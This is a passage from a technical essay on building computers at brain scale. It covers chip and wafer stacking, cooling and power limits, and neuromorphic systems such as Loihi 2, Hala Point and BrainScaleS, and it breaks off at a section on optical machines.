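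Flash density is still rising quickly. Kioxia (2026) has doubled the stack to 32 chips and eight terabytes. The package is less than two millimetres high, according to Kioxia's *Leading the AI Evolution with Innovative 2mm Flash Memory Assembly Technology*. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* reports that the company's newest chip stores 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. In August, Samsung (2026) showed a flash chip with more than 400 layers of cells. Kioxia and its partner SanDisk hope to pass 1,000 layers by bonding several arrays of cells together, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia, SanDisk to Demonstrate QLC NAND Using Multi-Stacked Cell Architecture* (2026).

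But a machine also has to read the weights that flash stores. Kioxia's 2024 chip transfers 3.6 billion bits per second on each data line. If every package had 16 such lines, 200 packages could deliver 1.4 terabytes per second. A network with 10^14 synapses needs 800 terabytes per second at one spike per second. Filling the brain's whole volume with flash would raise the total to about 40 terabytes per second, a twentieth of what the network needs. Flash cells also wear out after a limited number of rewrites, so they suit fixed weights better than weights that change with learning.

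### Why logic chips are nearly flat

Flash makers can stack hundreds of layers because almost every cell is idle at any moment, and idle cells need no power to hold their charge. Logic circuits switch all the time, which produces heat. If engineers stack ten processors that each give off 100 watts per square centimetre under a cooler, the cooler must remove 1,000 watts per square centimetre. Heat from the bottom processor must also pass through the nine hot processors above it.

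Heat leaves through surfaces, so larger blocks are harder to cool. Doubling every dimension of a block multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four. DeBenedictis concludes in *Scaling to Nanotechnology Limits with the PIMS Computer Architecture* that chips can keep getting taller without giving off more heat per unit of surface only if they use adiabatic circuits, which recover most of the energy in their signals.

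The energy these circuits lose per switch is roughly proportional to their speed. At a tenth of the speed, each switch wastes a tenth of the energy and happens a tenth as often, so the circuit gives off a hundredth of the heat. A hundred layers at that speed would produce no more heat than one layer at full speed but do ten times the work. The brain is similar in that it has a great many slow elements spread through a volume. DeBenedictis estimates that his architecture could emulate neurons at 1/80,000 of the usual cost per operation. The estimate comes from an analysis of physical effects that others had demonstrated, not from a working machine.

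Electric power also has to reach every chip in the stack. A stack that uses 1,000 watts at one volt draws 1,000 amperes, and the current for the upper chips has to pass through the lower ones. The vertical wires that carry this current take up area that would otherwise hold circuits. Ruch, Brunschwiler and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory point out that even on a single high-performance processor, power pins easily outnumber signal pins.

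Stacking also makes defects more damaging. If each layer works with probability y and a stack needs all n layers, the stack works with probability y^n. Ohara (2026), in *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功！*, reports that an improved version of Samsung's 2-nanometre process now has a yield of over 70%. At exactly 70%, four untested layers would all work 24% of the time, and ten layers less than 3% of the time. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing chips before stacking them, or by adding spare circuits and routing around faulty ones. A neural network might also tolerate a few dead neurons, whereas a single wrong bit can make a conventional program fail.

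### Stacked transistors

Stacking has become attractive because shrinking transistors now increases density less than it used to. Shilov's interview *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* gives density gains of about 30% from TSMC's N5 process to N3, 15% from N3 to N2, and 7 to 10% from N2 to A16. TSMC promises that A14, which it plans to produce in volume in 2028, will be about 20% denser than N2. TSMC (2026) expects its A13 process to take up 6% less area than A14.

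Ordinary logic uses n-type and p-type transistors, which conduct through negative and positive charges respectively, placed side by side. A stacked transistor puts one type on top of the other, so the pair takes up less area. Ohara reports that Samsung showed its first stacked device in 2024, with neighbouring gates 48 nanometres apart, and in 2025 used stacked transistors to build a memory cell and an inverter, the simplest logic gate. Ohara adds that in 2026 the company reduced the spacing to 42 nanometres but showed only individual transistors. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) lists this as the smallest spacing so far for such a device. Samsung's *From GAA to 3D Stacked FET* explains that the insulating layer between the two transistors must be thick enough to prevent interference between them, but thin and even enough to leave room for both gates.

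In June 2026, IBM announced a rival design whose two layers are made on separate wafers and bonded together. IBM claims in *What is a nanostack?* that the design fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, almost twice the density of its earlier 2-nanometre technology. The design isn't ready for industry. IBM says it still needs, among other things, a bonding layer that conducts heat better, new inspection methods and new design software. Imec, a Belgian research centre whose roadmaps guide much of the industry, did not expect mass production of stacked transistors before the 0.7-nanometre generation, called A7, according to Bits&Chips' *Samsung bets on forksheet architecture at 1nm*. Imec still considers them viable at that generation, according to Shilov (2026) in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

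Stacked transistors will help, but each device has only two layers. A perfect doubling would raise the density of N2-style memory, measured at full wafer thickness, from a fourteenth of the cortex's to a seventh. Increasing it further requires stacking whole chips or wafers.

### Stacks of chips and whole wafers

Memory makers already stack chips to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used by AI processors. Today these stacks sit beside the processor. In August 2026 Samsung showed a concept called zHBM that puts the stack directly above the processor, so that data travels a much shorter distance. Samsung's next generation of conventional stacks is HBM5, and the company claims zHBM will have ten times its memory density, three times its energy efficiency and less than half its resistance to heat flow. These are targets for a concept model, and outside engineers have no product to measure.

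Wafer-scale integration shortens the wires within a single layer by leaving the wafer whole. A factory normally prints dozens or hundreds of chips on a wafer, cuts them apart, packages them and reconnects some of them on a circuit board. Signals between those chips must pass through a limited number of pins and along comparatively long wires. On an uncut wafer, thousands of fine wires can connect neighbouring regions. The American company Cerebras sells processors of this kind, each about 46,000 square millimetres in area. Every wafer has some defects, so the design includes spare cores and routes around the faults.

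Cerebras's 2024 wafer-scale processor has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, enough to hold about 7.5 × 10^10 synaptic weights at 4.7 bits each. Storing 10^14 weights would therefore require more than 1,300 wafers.

Arvind Kumar of IBM and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Toward Human-Scale Brain Computing Using 3D Wafer Scale Integration* (2017), proposing stacks of entire wafers with many simple processors placed among the memory. They used a simple model of the brain's short and long connections to estimate the memory, bandwidth, delay and power that such a machine would need. They concluded that a primate-scale brain could be built with technologies that were nearly ready, but that a human-scale brain would need significant further innovation.

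A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Covered entirely with TSMC's current N2 memory, it would store 2.7 × 10^12 bits, and a stack of 175 wafers would hold 10^14 weights. At full thickness, the stack would take up 9.6 litres. Manufacturers can thin silicon to well under a tenth of a millimetre, since Kioxia stacks 32 flash chips in less than two millimetres. At a tenth of a millimetre per wafer, the stack would take up about 1.2 litres, roughly the volume of a human brain.

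This stack would have no processors, no cooling channels and no record of which neuron connects to which. Storing the full eight bytes per synapse would take about 2,400 wafers and 17 litres. At 10^15 synapses, the volume would be ten times that. Kumar and colleagues' caution about human scale therefore still seems justified for a machine that keeps everything in fast memory. Engineers have built neuromorphic hardware on the scale of a single wafer, such as the Chinese system DarwinWafer, but a human-scale machine of this kind would need thousands of wafers.

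### Cooling and powering a stack from inside

The same blood vessels bring fuel to the brain and carry heat away, which solves two of these problems at once. Ruch and colleagues proposed copying this arrangement in computers. Their 2011 paper, *Toward 5-Dimensional Scaling*, argues that density itself can make computers more efficient, and they explain the mechanism in a summary for the magazine *ERCIM News*.

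The argument for packing chips into a dense block is that shorter wires would let each operation use less energy and finish sooner. Transistors have shrunk but chips have not, so wires have become long relative to transistors. Switching a one-millimetre wire now takes more than ten times the energy of switching a transistor, whereas 25 years earlier the two were about equal. Wire delays have also grown relative to transistor delays, and a processor could wait several hundred to several thousand clock cycles for data from main memory. Because each operation would use less energy, the block would have less heat to remove, which would make dense packing easier.

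Ruch and colleagues attribute part of the delay to a failure of Rent's rule. The rule is an empirical pattern in which the number of wires leaving a group of circuits grows as a power of the number of circuits inside:

T = t × g^p

Under Rent's rule, the number of wires leaving a group of circuits equals the number of wires per circuit times the number of circuits raised to a power p, which is usually between 0.5 and 0.8. With p at 0.75, doubling the circuits multiplies the outgoing wires by 1.7. Doubling the area of a flat group lengthens its edge by a factor of only 1.4, while doubling the volume of a solid block increases its surface by a factor of 1.6. A three-dimensional machine can therefore come closer to giving every region the connections it needs. On a flat chip, the number of wires drops abruptly at the edge because the package has too few pins.

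Ruch and colleagues would cool the block by pumping liquid through microscopic channels in the silicon. They say water removes heat 4,000 times more effectively than air. Their group had already built Aquasar, a water-cooled computer at ETH Zurich that helped to heat a building with its warm waste water. Aquasar's coolers sat on top of the chips. Channels inside a stack would bring the coolant within a fraction of a millimetre of every circuit, but would leave less room for vertical wires.

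Supplying power through the same liquid is the more speculative half of the plan. The coolant would contain dissolved chemicals that a plant outside the computer keeps charged, as in a flow battery, and electrodes in the chips would draw current from the liquid. This would free the space that power wiring now occupies. Ruch and colleagues say that such systems deliver more power for their size than the brain's own chemistry, but would have difficulty powering a processor at full load. They hoped the whole approach would eventually fit a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s into the space of a desktop PC. Today, nine of LineShine's 22,680 nodes together have that peak speed.

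### A 1.3-litre machine at three speeds

The table shows how much heat a machine would have to shed at three speeds if it used as much energy per operation as the brain and fit into a 1.3-litre cube, about 11 centimetres wide. The last column shows how much water would carry that heat away if the water warmed by 20 degrees Celsius as it passed through.

| Speed relative to the brain | Power | Watts per cubic centimetre | Watts per square centimetre of outer surface | Water per second |
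|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 W | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.24 millilitres |
| 1,000 | 20 kW | 15 | 28 | 0.24 litres |
| 1,000,000 | 20 MW | 15,000 | 28,000 | 240 litres |

Cooling is not a problem at brain speed. About three quarters of a litre of blood flows through the human brain each minute, and the brain's 20 watts of heat warms that blood by only about 0.4 °C.

At 1,000 times brain speed, the machine is difficult but plausible. If it were solid silicon, which conducts heat well, cooling the outside might almost be enough. The centre of a uniformly heated ball is hotter than its surface by qr²/6k, where r is the radius, q is the heat produced per unit volume and k is the thermal conductivity. For 1.3 litres of pure silicon producing 20 kilowatts, the difference is about 80 degrees. It would be much larger in a real stack, which contains layers of glass-like insulation and bonding material that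 conduct heat poorly. Water channels inside the block would easily solve this. If channels a tenth of a millimetre wide filled half the block, the water would move at 4 centimetres per second under a pressure of about 0.14 atmospheres, and the pump would need only a few watts.

At a million times brain speed, the same water would have to move at 40 metres per second. The formula for smooth flow then gives a pressure of about 140 atmospheres and more than 3 megawatts of pumping power, and turbulence would raise both. If the water boiled instead, 9 litres per second would be enough, but it would produce about 15 cubic metres of steam per second at atmospheric pressure. Without internal cooling, each square centimetre of the machine's outer surface would have to shed more than four times the roughly 6,300 watts that the same area of the Sun's surface gives off. Supplying the power looks just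 as difficult, because delivering 20 megawatts at one volt would take a current of 20 million amperes into an object the size of a head.

Laboratory coolers have removed heat at about the necessary rate, but only over tiny areas. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease of Stanford removed 790 watts per square centimetre with water flowing through channels cut into silicon (*High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI*, 1981). *Co-designing electronics with microfluidics for more sustainable cooling* (van Erp et al., 2020) reported more than 1,700. If the 1.3-litre machine consisted of layers one millimetre thick, including their channels, it would have 13,000 square centimetres of silicon to cool. Each square centimetre would give off about 1.5 watts if the machine ran at 20 kilowatts, and about 1,500 at 20 megawatts. The fastest version would therefore need cooling close to the best laboratory result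 over all 1.3 square metres at once, and the pipes that feed the channels would have to fit in the same volume.

The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the hardware matches the brain's energy per operation. A machine that used ten times as much energy per operation would reach 15,000 watts per cubic centimetre at 100,000 times brain speed.

### How much density a large machine needs

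A supercomputer can be much larger than a brain. LineShine, which fills a hall, simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, and floor space is a small part of what such a machine costs. Spreading the parts out also makes them easier to cool, supply and repair. Density matters mainly because shorter wires save time and energy.

The time saved is important only for very fast machines. Even the fastest axons take a millisecond to carry a signal across 10 centimetres of brain, and in that time light covers 200 kilometres of optical fibre, so distance hardly matters for a machine that runs at brain speed. At 1,000 times brain speed, the equivalent signals would have one microsecond, enough to cross 200 metres of fibre, so the machine could still fill a large building if switches added little delay. At a million times brain speed, they would have one nanosecond, enough for 20 centimetres. Signals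 that take 10 milliseconds in the brain would have 10 nanoseconds, enough for two metres.

Brain-like density therefore starts to help with speed at about the point where cooling makes it impractical. A less dense machine would be much easier to build. If 20 megawatts were spread through a cube two metres wide (8,000 litres), the heat density would be 2.5 watts per cubic centimetre, a sixth of that in the small machine at 1,000 times brain speed. The designer would have to keep the neurons with the fastest connections close together, as evolution largely had to.

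The energy saved by dense packing matters at any speed. Suppose every spike travels once across the machine as a 32-bit message, at 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the lower end of Cannell's range for wires on chips. With 86 billion neurons firing 0.7 times a second, sending these messages 10 centimetres would use about 2 watts. Sending them two metres would use 39 watts, nearly twice the brain's total power use, and a machine running a million times faster would use 39 megawatts on top of its original 20 megawatts. Better cables could reduce this several times over, and so could a layout that keeps most messages local. But a spike usually has thousands of destinations, and if they are scattered across the machine, each may need a separate message.

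## Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips keep synaptic weights beside the circuits that use them, so only the spikes have to travel. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) used 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips to simulate the brain of an adult fruit fly. Biologists have mapped all of that brain's 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

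### A spike's path through the chip

Each Loihi 2 chip has 120 usable processors called neurocores. Each neurocore updates its own group of neurons and has 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. The neurocores have no common memory, so a spike has to reach every neurocore that stores one of the sending neuron's synapses.

When a neuron fires, its neurocore sends a short message containing the numbers of the target chip and neurocore and a position in that neurocore's index. The receiving neurocore looks up the position and finds a list of synapses, each with a weight, a delay and the number of a local neuron. Each neuron has several running totals, one for each of the coming time steps, and the neurocore adds each weight to the total that matches its delay. A weight with a delay of 18 steps goes into the total that the neuron will read 18 steps later.

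At every step, the neurocore updates each of its neurons. In the fly model, a neuron has an input level g and a voltage v, measured in millivolts above its resting value. With time in milliseconds, they follow two equations:

dg/dt = −g/5

dv/dt = (g − v)/20

Arriving weights raise or lower g, which fades within several milliseconds, and the voltage v moves toward g. If v passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, both values return to zero and the neuron stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds. Each unit of weight adds 0.275 millivolts to g, so one spike through a synapse of weight 100 adds 27.5 millivolts. By these equations, v peaks about 9 milliseconds later at about 4.3 millivolts, too low to fire the neuron. Two such spikes arriving together would raise v past the threshold. The neurocore would then send messages for the new spike, and the process would repeat at their destinations.

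### When sparse activity saves energy

The chip performs these lookups and additions only when a message arrives. A neuron that fires 0.7 times a second is silent in more than 9,999 of every 10,000 0.1-millisecond steps, and during those steps it sends no messages and triggers no weight lookups. The chip still uses some energy during those steps, because it updates every neuron at every step and its transistors leak current even when idle.

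A spike also takes more work to handle than a multiplication on a graphics processor. Each spike carries an address and triggers a lookup, whereas a graphics processor can read weights in order and use each one for many inputs. If most neurons are active most of the time, a neuromorphic chip does the same arithmetic as a graphics processor and also has to handle the spikes.

Wang and colleagues measured how neural activity affects simulation speed. They first stimulated about 20 of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, which activated only 0.3% of the brain's neurons. They then made every neuron fire at random at a set rate. The table shows how long one simulated second took on Loihi 2 and in Brian 2, a simulator for ordinary computers.

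| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | Loihi 2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 82 times |
| 0.5 | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 54 times |
| 5 | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 11 times |
| 40 | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 2.4 times |

Human neurons probably average 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the range in which Loihi 2 has its largest advantage. But Wang and colleagues measured time, not energy, and didn't test a simulator that runs on graphics processors, which might have been a stronger competitor than Brian 2.

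Efficiency ratings can depend just as heavily on sparsity. Intel reports that Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, performs up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on a conventional neural network. Engineers had removed nine in ten of the network's connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so only about one multiplication in a hundred was necessary. The input was random noise, so the test measured speed and power but not whether such a sparse network still did anything useful.

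Intel also gives Hala Point a top speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional networks. But by Intel's figures, the machine processes just over 380 trillion synapses per second, which is 0.76 quadrillion operations if each synapse counts as a multiplication and an addition. Most of the 20 quadrillion are probably operations the machine skips because the result would be zero.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per second per watt and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor at 5.65 trillion. It gives Loihi 2's power use as 2.26 watts, which is Hala Point's maximum of 2,600 watts divided by its 1,152 chips. The comparison therefore probably relies on Intel's sparse test, and it is weak evidence of how the two chips would compare on a network with all its connections.

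### Digital, analog and memristor designs

Loihi 2 is a digital chip, so it stores voltages and weights as binary numbers and calculates each update. Digital designs give the same answer every time, and any modern chip factory can make them. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is also digital, but it uses simple general-purpose processors, 18 to a chip, instead of special neuron circuits. It adds a router that can copy a spike to many destinations. SpiNNcloud Systems sells its successor, SpiNNaker2.

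In an analog design, a circuit behaves like a neuron without calculating the neuron's equations. A capacitor's charge represents the neuron's voltage, arriving spikes add current, and the charge leaks away as it does through a cell membrane. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, works this way, though its spikes travel as digital signals. Its circuits charge and drain so quickly that they can simulate a second of brain activity in a tenth of a millisecond.

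Analog circuits are hard to make uniform. Two neurons with the same design behave slightly differently, and their behaviour can drift, so engineers have to calibrate them. BrainScaleS weights have only four bits, or 16 levels. An analog machine also needs a separate circuit for every neuron, while a digital processor can update hundreds of neurons in turn.

Memristor designs go further and use the memory itself to do arithmetic. A memristor is a component whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) engineers can set and which keeps that setting without power. If the conductance stands for a weight and the voltage across the component for an input, the current is their product, by Ohm's law. A grid of memristors can have one input on each row, and the currents that flow into a column add up on its wire:

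I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

Each column therefore computes a weighted sum at once, without moving any weights. IBM's HERMES chip has 64 cores that work like this. Their memory cells are made of a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered. According to Katti and colleagues, HERMES performs 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt in its less precise mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise one. The second figure is less than half the H100's rating. HERMES uses an older manufacturing process than the H100, so a newer version could do better. But the memory cells vary from one to the next, hold few weights for their area, and need extra circuits to convert between analog and digital signals. Katti and colleagues consider digital designs closest to commercial use and memristor designs furthest from it.

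### The largest machines

Intel announced Hala Point in 2024 as the world's largest neuromorphic system and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It is about the size of a microwave oven. In 2025 Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab presented Darwin Monkey, which still appears to be the largest such system. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes it as running billions of neurons on household levels of power. Its builders say it has more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts.

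Zhejiang researchers also built DarwinWafer, which mounts 64 chips on a single silicon wafer so that spikes don't have to cross circuit boards (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, *DarwinWafer*, 2025). The table compares the three machines with one wafer of BrainScaleS.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W | – |
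| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2,600 W | 20 times real time when full |
| DarwinWafer | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 43 | about 100 W | 64 trillion synaptic operations per second |
| BrainScaleS wafer | nearly 200,000 | 44 million | 224 | – | 10,000 times real time |

All four machines have far fewer synapses per neuron than the 1,000 to 10,000 in a human brain, so they look much closer to brain scale by neuron count than by synapse count. Intel compares Hala Point to an owl's brain, but only by number of neurons.

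Zhu and colleagues mapped a mouse brain onto 32 chips, half of DarwinWafer. These chips hold about 75 million neurons, which is enough for a mouse, but only 3.2 billion synapses. To measure how faithfully the mapped version kept the brain's connectivity, they report a rank correlation of 0.645, compared with 0.896 for the much smaller zebrafish brain, two of which fit on one chip.

DarwinWafer uses 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation, according to Zhu and colleagues. Dividing its 100-watt power draw by its peak speed gives 1.6 picojoules, so the two figures probably describe different workloads. The same calculation gives about 7 picojoules for Hala Point at full power. The brain uses an estimated 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules, at least five times less than the lowest of these figures.

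Sandia also has a SpiNNaker2 machine, which is much smaller than Hala Point, with a reported capacity of 150 to 180 million neurons.

Western Sydney University's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* announced a more ambitious machine, DeepSouth, in December 2023. The university said it would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, rivalling the human brain. Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* gave April 2024 as the deadline and noted that the university had released few details of the hardware. Both articles came out before the machine was due, and it's unclear whether DeepSouth ever reached its planned speed.

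A speed of 228 trillion operations per second does not show that a machine can hold a brain-sized network. Hala Point's 380 trillion is higher and also within the brain's range of 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second, as estimated from Olin-Ammentorp's figures, but Hala Point has room for less than 1% of the brain's synapses. Running it more slowly can't make up for this, because every synapse needs its own place in the chips' memory.

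### Connections that don't fit

Real brains are also harder to fit onto these chips than the advertised capacities suggest. Most neurons in the fly's brain have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356. Wang and colleagues first merged all synapses that linked the same two neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. Even then, some neurons had too many inputs to fit in a single neurocore's memory.

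One of the two storage methods Wang and colleagues tried gives each sending neuron its own list of synapses on the receiving neurocore, so a firing neuron sends only one message to each neurocore, however many targets it has there. But this method took 20 chips, and they had to limit every neuron to 4,096 inputs.

The other method fitted the whole network onto 12 chips by letting inputs share entries. If 50 neurons connect to the same target with the same weight, one stored entry can serve them all. Nine-bit weights have only 512 possible values, so no target needs more than 512 entries, and the most any target needed was 165. This method increases traffic, because a firing neuron has to send a separate message for every connection. It also rules out ordinary learning, because if one of the 50 connections changed its weight, it would need its own entry.

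By Intel's figures, 12 chips can hold about 12 million neurons and 1.3 billion synapses. The fly's brain used roughly 1% of each. Some memory was still free, but the instructions for sending spikes had reached their maximum size.

BrainScaleS is limited instead by its wiring, which can't always make every connection a network needs. Each neuron circuit accepts 224 inputs, and engineers can join up to 64 circuits to form one neuron with more than 14,000 inputs. Spikes travel along shared wires, each carrying signals from up to 64 neurons. A wire reaches the synapses through circuits called synapse drivers, but it has switches to only some of these drivers. If other wires have taken all the drivers it can use, it loses every connection it was supposed to make on that part of the wafer.

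Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, measured these losses for random networks. In a network of 10,000 neurons where any two had a 1% chance of being connected, more than 10% of synapses could not be placed on the wafer. At a 5% chance, the loss was over 25%. These networks have only about one million and five million synapses, while the wafer has 44 million, so a connection can fail even on a mostly empty machine if no route reaches a free synapse. In theory the 1% network should have lost almost nothing, and better mapping software than the early version used in these tests might recover many of the lost synapses.

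### Scaling Hala Point to a human brain

Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 75 copies of Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion. At 2,600 watts each, they would use about 0.2 megawatts. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 copies and 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power.

Even the second estimate is probably much too low, because Intel's synapse count leaves little more than one bit of memory per synapse. Hala Point has 140,544 neurocores with 128 kilobytes each, or about 18 gigabytes in total, for 128 billion synapses. The machine could reach that number only if its synapses had one-bit weights or shared entries, as in the fly simulation. The table shows how the estimate grows with more realistic assumptions.

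| What the copies must hold | Copies | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^14 synapses, at Intel's stated capacity | 780 | 2 MW |
| 10^14 separate 8-bit weights and nothing else | 5,400 | 14 MW |
| 10^14 connections, packed as in the fly simulation | 69,000 | 180 MW |

With 10^15 synapses, the last three rows would be ten times as large. The bottom row is a pessimistic estimate, since Wang and colleagues were fitting one unusual network onto a research chip and expected better tools and hardware to help. But it is the only row based on the wiring of a real brain.

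The rows all leave out the energy for cooling and the links between copies, which would have to carry spikes across a large building. They also leave out dendrites and the additional memory that a learning synapse needs. But the estimates use Hala Point's maximum power, and a real-time simulation might need less. Intel claims that a full machine runs 20 times faster than the brain, but that speed must depend on the network, because the simulation of the fly's brain filled about 1% of Hala Point's chips and only just ran in real time at five spikes per second per neuron.

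Such a machine would also be very large. If Hala Point takes up 60 litres, it holds about 2,000 synapses per cubic millimetre, compared with 146 million in the sample of human cortex. The 780 copies would fill about 47 cubic metres, not counting space for cables and cooling.

### The cortical microcircuit race

Peak ratings from different manufacturers are hard to compare, but one network has run on almost every kind of hardware. It models the tissue under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with nearly 80,000 simple spiking neurons and about 300 million synapses. Its designers published it in 2014, and it became a standard test because it gives every neuron a realistic number of connections. Senk, Kurth and colleagues, many of whom had helped to build the competing systems, collected the results in *Constructive community race* (2025).

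The test scores systems on the time they take to simulate one second of activity and the energy they use per synaptic event. Energy is measured at the wall socket so that it includes idle parts and communication. A simulated second contains about 960 million synaptic events. The table shows selected results, including two from FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

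| System | Year | Chip process | Time per simulated second | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary computers | 2018 | 22 nm | 2.5 s | 9.9 microjoules |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 130 nm | 20 s | 4.4 microjoules |
| SpiNNaker, improved software | 2019 | 130 nm | 1 s | 0.60 microjoules |
| One ordinary computer | 2022 | 7 nm | 0.67 s | 0.33 microjoules |
| IBM machine with 345 FPGAs | 2022 | 28 nm | 0.25 s | 0.28 microjoules |
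| One graphics processor | 2023 | 5 nm | 0.27 s | 0.074 microjoules |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 28 nm | 0.05 s | 0.048 microjoules |

The specialised systems have little or no advantage in energy use. The best of them, neuroAIx, is five times faster than a consumer graphics processor but uses only a third less energy per event. SpiNNaker uses eight times as much energy per event as the graphics processor.

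Senk and colleagues argue that the designs seem less advantageous than they are because the chips use old technology. SpiNNaker's manufacturing process was already old, and neuroAIx also uses much older technology than the graphics processor. They assume that halving the size of a chip's features fits four times as many transistors into the same area, and that the simulation then runs four times faster. Ordinary processors have roughly followed this pattern. If neuroAIx did too, a version with features of about 12 nanometres would run 100 times faster than the brain. This projection is plausible but optimistic, because shrinking transistors has brought smaller gains in power and speed since features fell below 65 nanometres.

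The specialised systems have a clearer advantage at very high speeds. To run 100 times faster than the brain, a machine has to simulate each tenth of a millisecond of brain activity in one microsecond. One of the fastest programs for graphics processors starts four tasks per step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. That limits the program to about ten times the brain's speed, however fast the arithmetic is. Ordinary computers linked by a network face a similar limit because a message takes 0.5 to 5 microseconds to arrive.

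BrainScaleS is faster than any system in the table, but it can hold only a reduced version of the network. It uses 0.012 microjoules per event on that version. Senk and colleagues estimate that the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, so even BrainScaleS uses 16,000 to 630,000 times as much energy.

These measurements are also far above the few picojoules that makers of neuromorphic chips advertise. They include the energy for updating neurons and for everything else in the machine. Simulating nearly 80,000 neurons at 10,000 steps per second takes almost 800 million neuron updates per simulated second, or almost one per synaptic event. At neuroAIx's energy per event, a brain-sized network with 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 events per second would need 3.4 to 34 megawatts.

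A weakness of the test, though, is that its synapses never change. A program can replace the weights with a single average for each group of neurons and still match the required activity. The IBM machine's program also regenerates its connections, which works only in a network that doesn't learn. Senk and colleagues therefore want further tests that include learning and several connected areas of cortex.

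### Why these machines don't run frontier AI

The most capable AI models run on graphics processors and similar chips, partly because of memory. Hala Point has 18 gigabytes of memory for synapses, less than a quarter of the 80 gigabytes in one H100. Storing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 55 Hala Points, which could use up to 143 kilowatts. Thirteen H100s could store the same model and use about 9 kilowatts.

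Training is harder still. Gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the output. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change usually has no effect and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. Researchers can replace the threshold with a smooth curve during training, or train an ordinary network and convert it to spikes afterwards. Loihi and SpiNNaker can also learn on the chip, but Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors still depend on models trained elsewhere, usually on graphics processors.

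Low precision makes this worse. A trained network can often work with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights, but training adds up many tiny changes, most of which would vanish if rounded to the 16 levels that 4 bits allow. Variation between analog components adds further errors.

Developers also designed the models around large, regular multiplications in which most of the numbers are not zero, so an event-driven chip has little to skip. Companies rely on batching too, which suits graphics processors. Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to work alongside graphics processors in data centres soon, because they lack the necessary software and support for batching, and too few machines exist. They expect the chips to be more useful in drones, robots and sensors, where power is scarce and a quick response matters. One team has already used Intel's Loihi to fly a small drone by sight.

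Advocates answer that the comparison is unfair because the technology has never had the chance to grow. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, researcher Brad Aimone says that small machines have forced people to think about small algorithms, and that the benefits will show best "at realistic brain-like scales". He points out that brains and AI models both become more capable as they grow. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that spiking networks would improve as quickly with size as conventional ones. Nobody has yet trained a spiking network that rivals the best AI models.

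Some advocates also think that AI models should change to suit the hardware. Katti and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Izhikevich to imitate the networks behind today's language models with spikes and lookup tables. Izhikevich says this would need 10,000 times less computation. If a method like that worked at full scale, sparse activity would again be an advantage. Aimone's colleague Craig Vineyard doesn't expect neuromorphic machines to replace all ordinary computers, but he thinks they could save a supercomputer a lot of energy by taking over some of its tasks.

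A stronger reply is that neuromorphic machines could run faster. Hala Point's memory can deliver 16 petabytes per second, nearly 5,000 times as much as an H100's. In principle, Hala Point could read its entire memory in about a microsecond, while an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its larger one. Intel stresses that Hala Point reaches its efficiency without batching, so it can respond to video or speech as the data arrives. A network that fits on such a machine could take far more steps per second than one on a graphics processor. But most of this advantage comes from keeping the weights on the chip, which doesn't require spikes. Cerebras's wafer-scale processors also keep their weights on the chip, and they run conventional AI models.

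## Optical machines

Optical processors can also store their weights where they do the arithmetic. The simplest kind works like a memristor grid, with light in place of current. Each component dims a beam by a fraction that represents a weight, and a detector adds up the products from several beams. To multiply a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix), the machine splits every beam into copies, one for each row of the matrix, and each row has its own components and detector.

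### Ways to multiply with light

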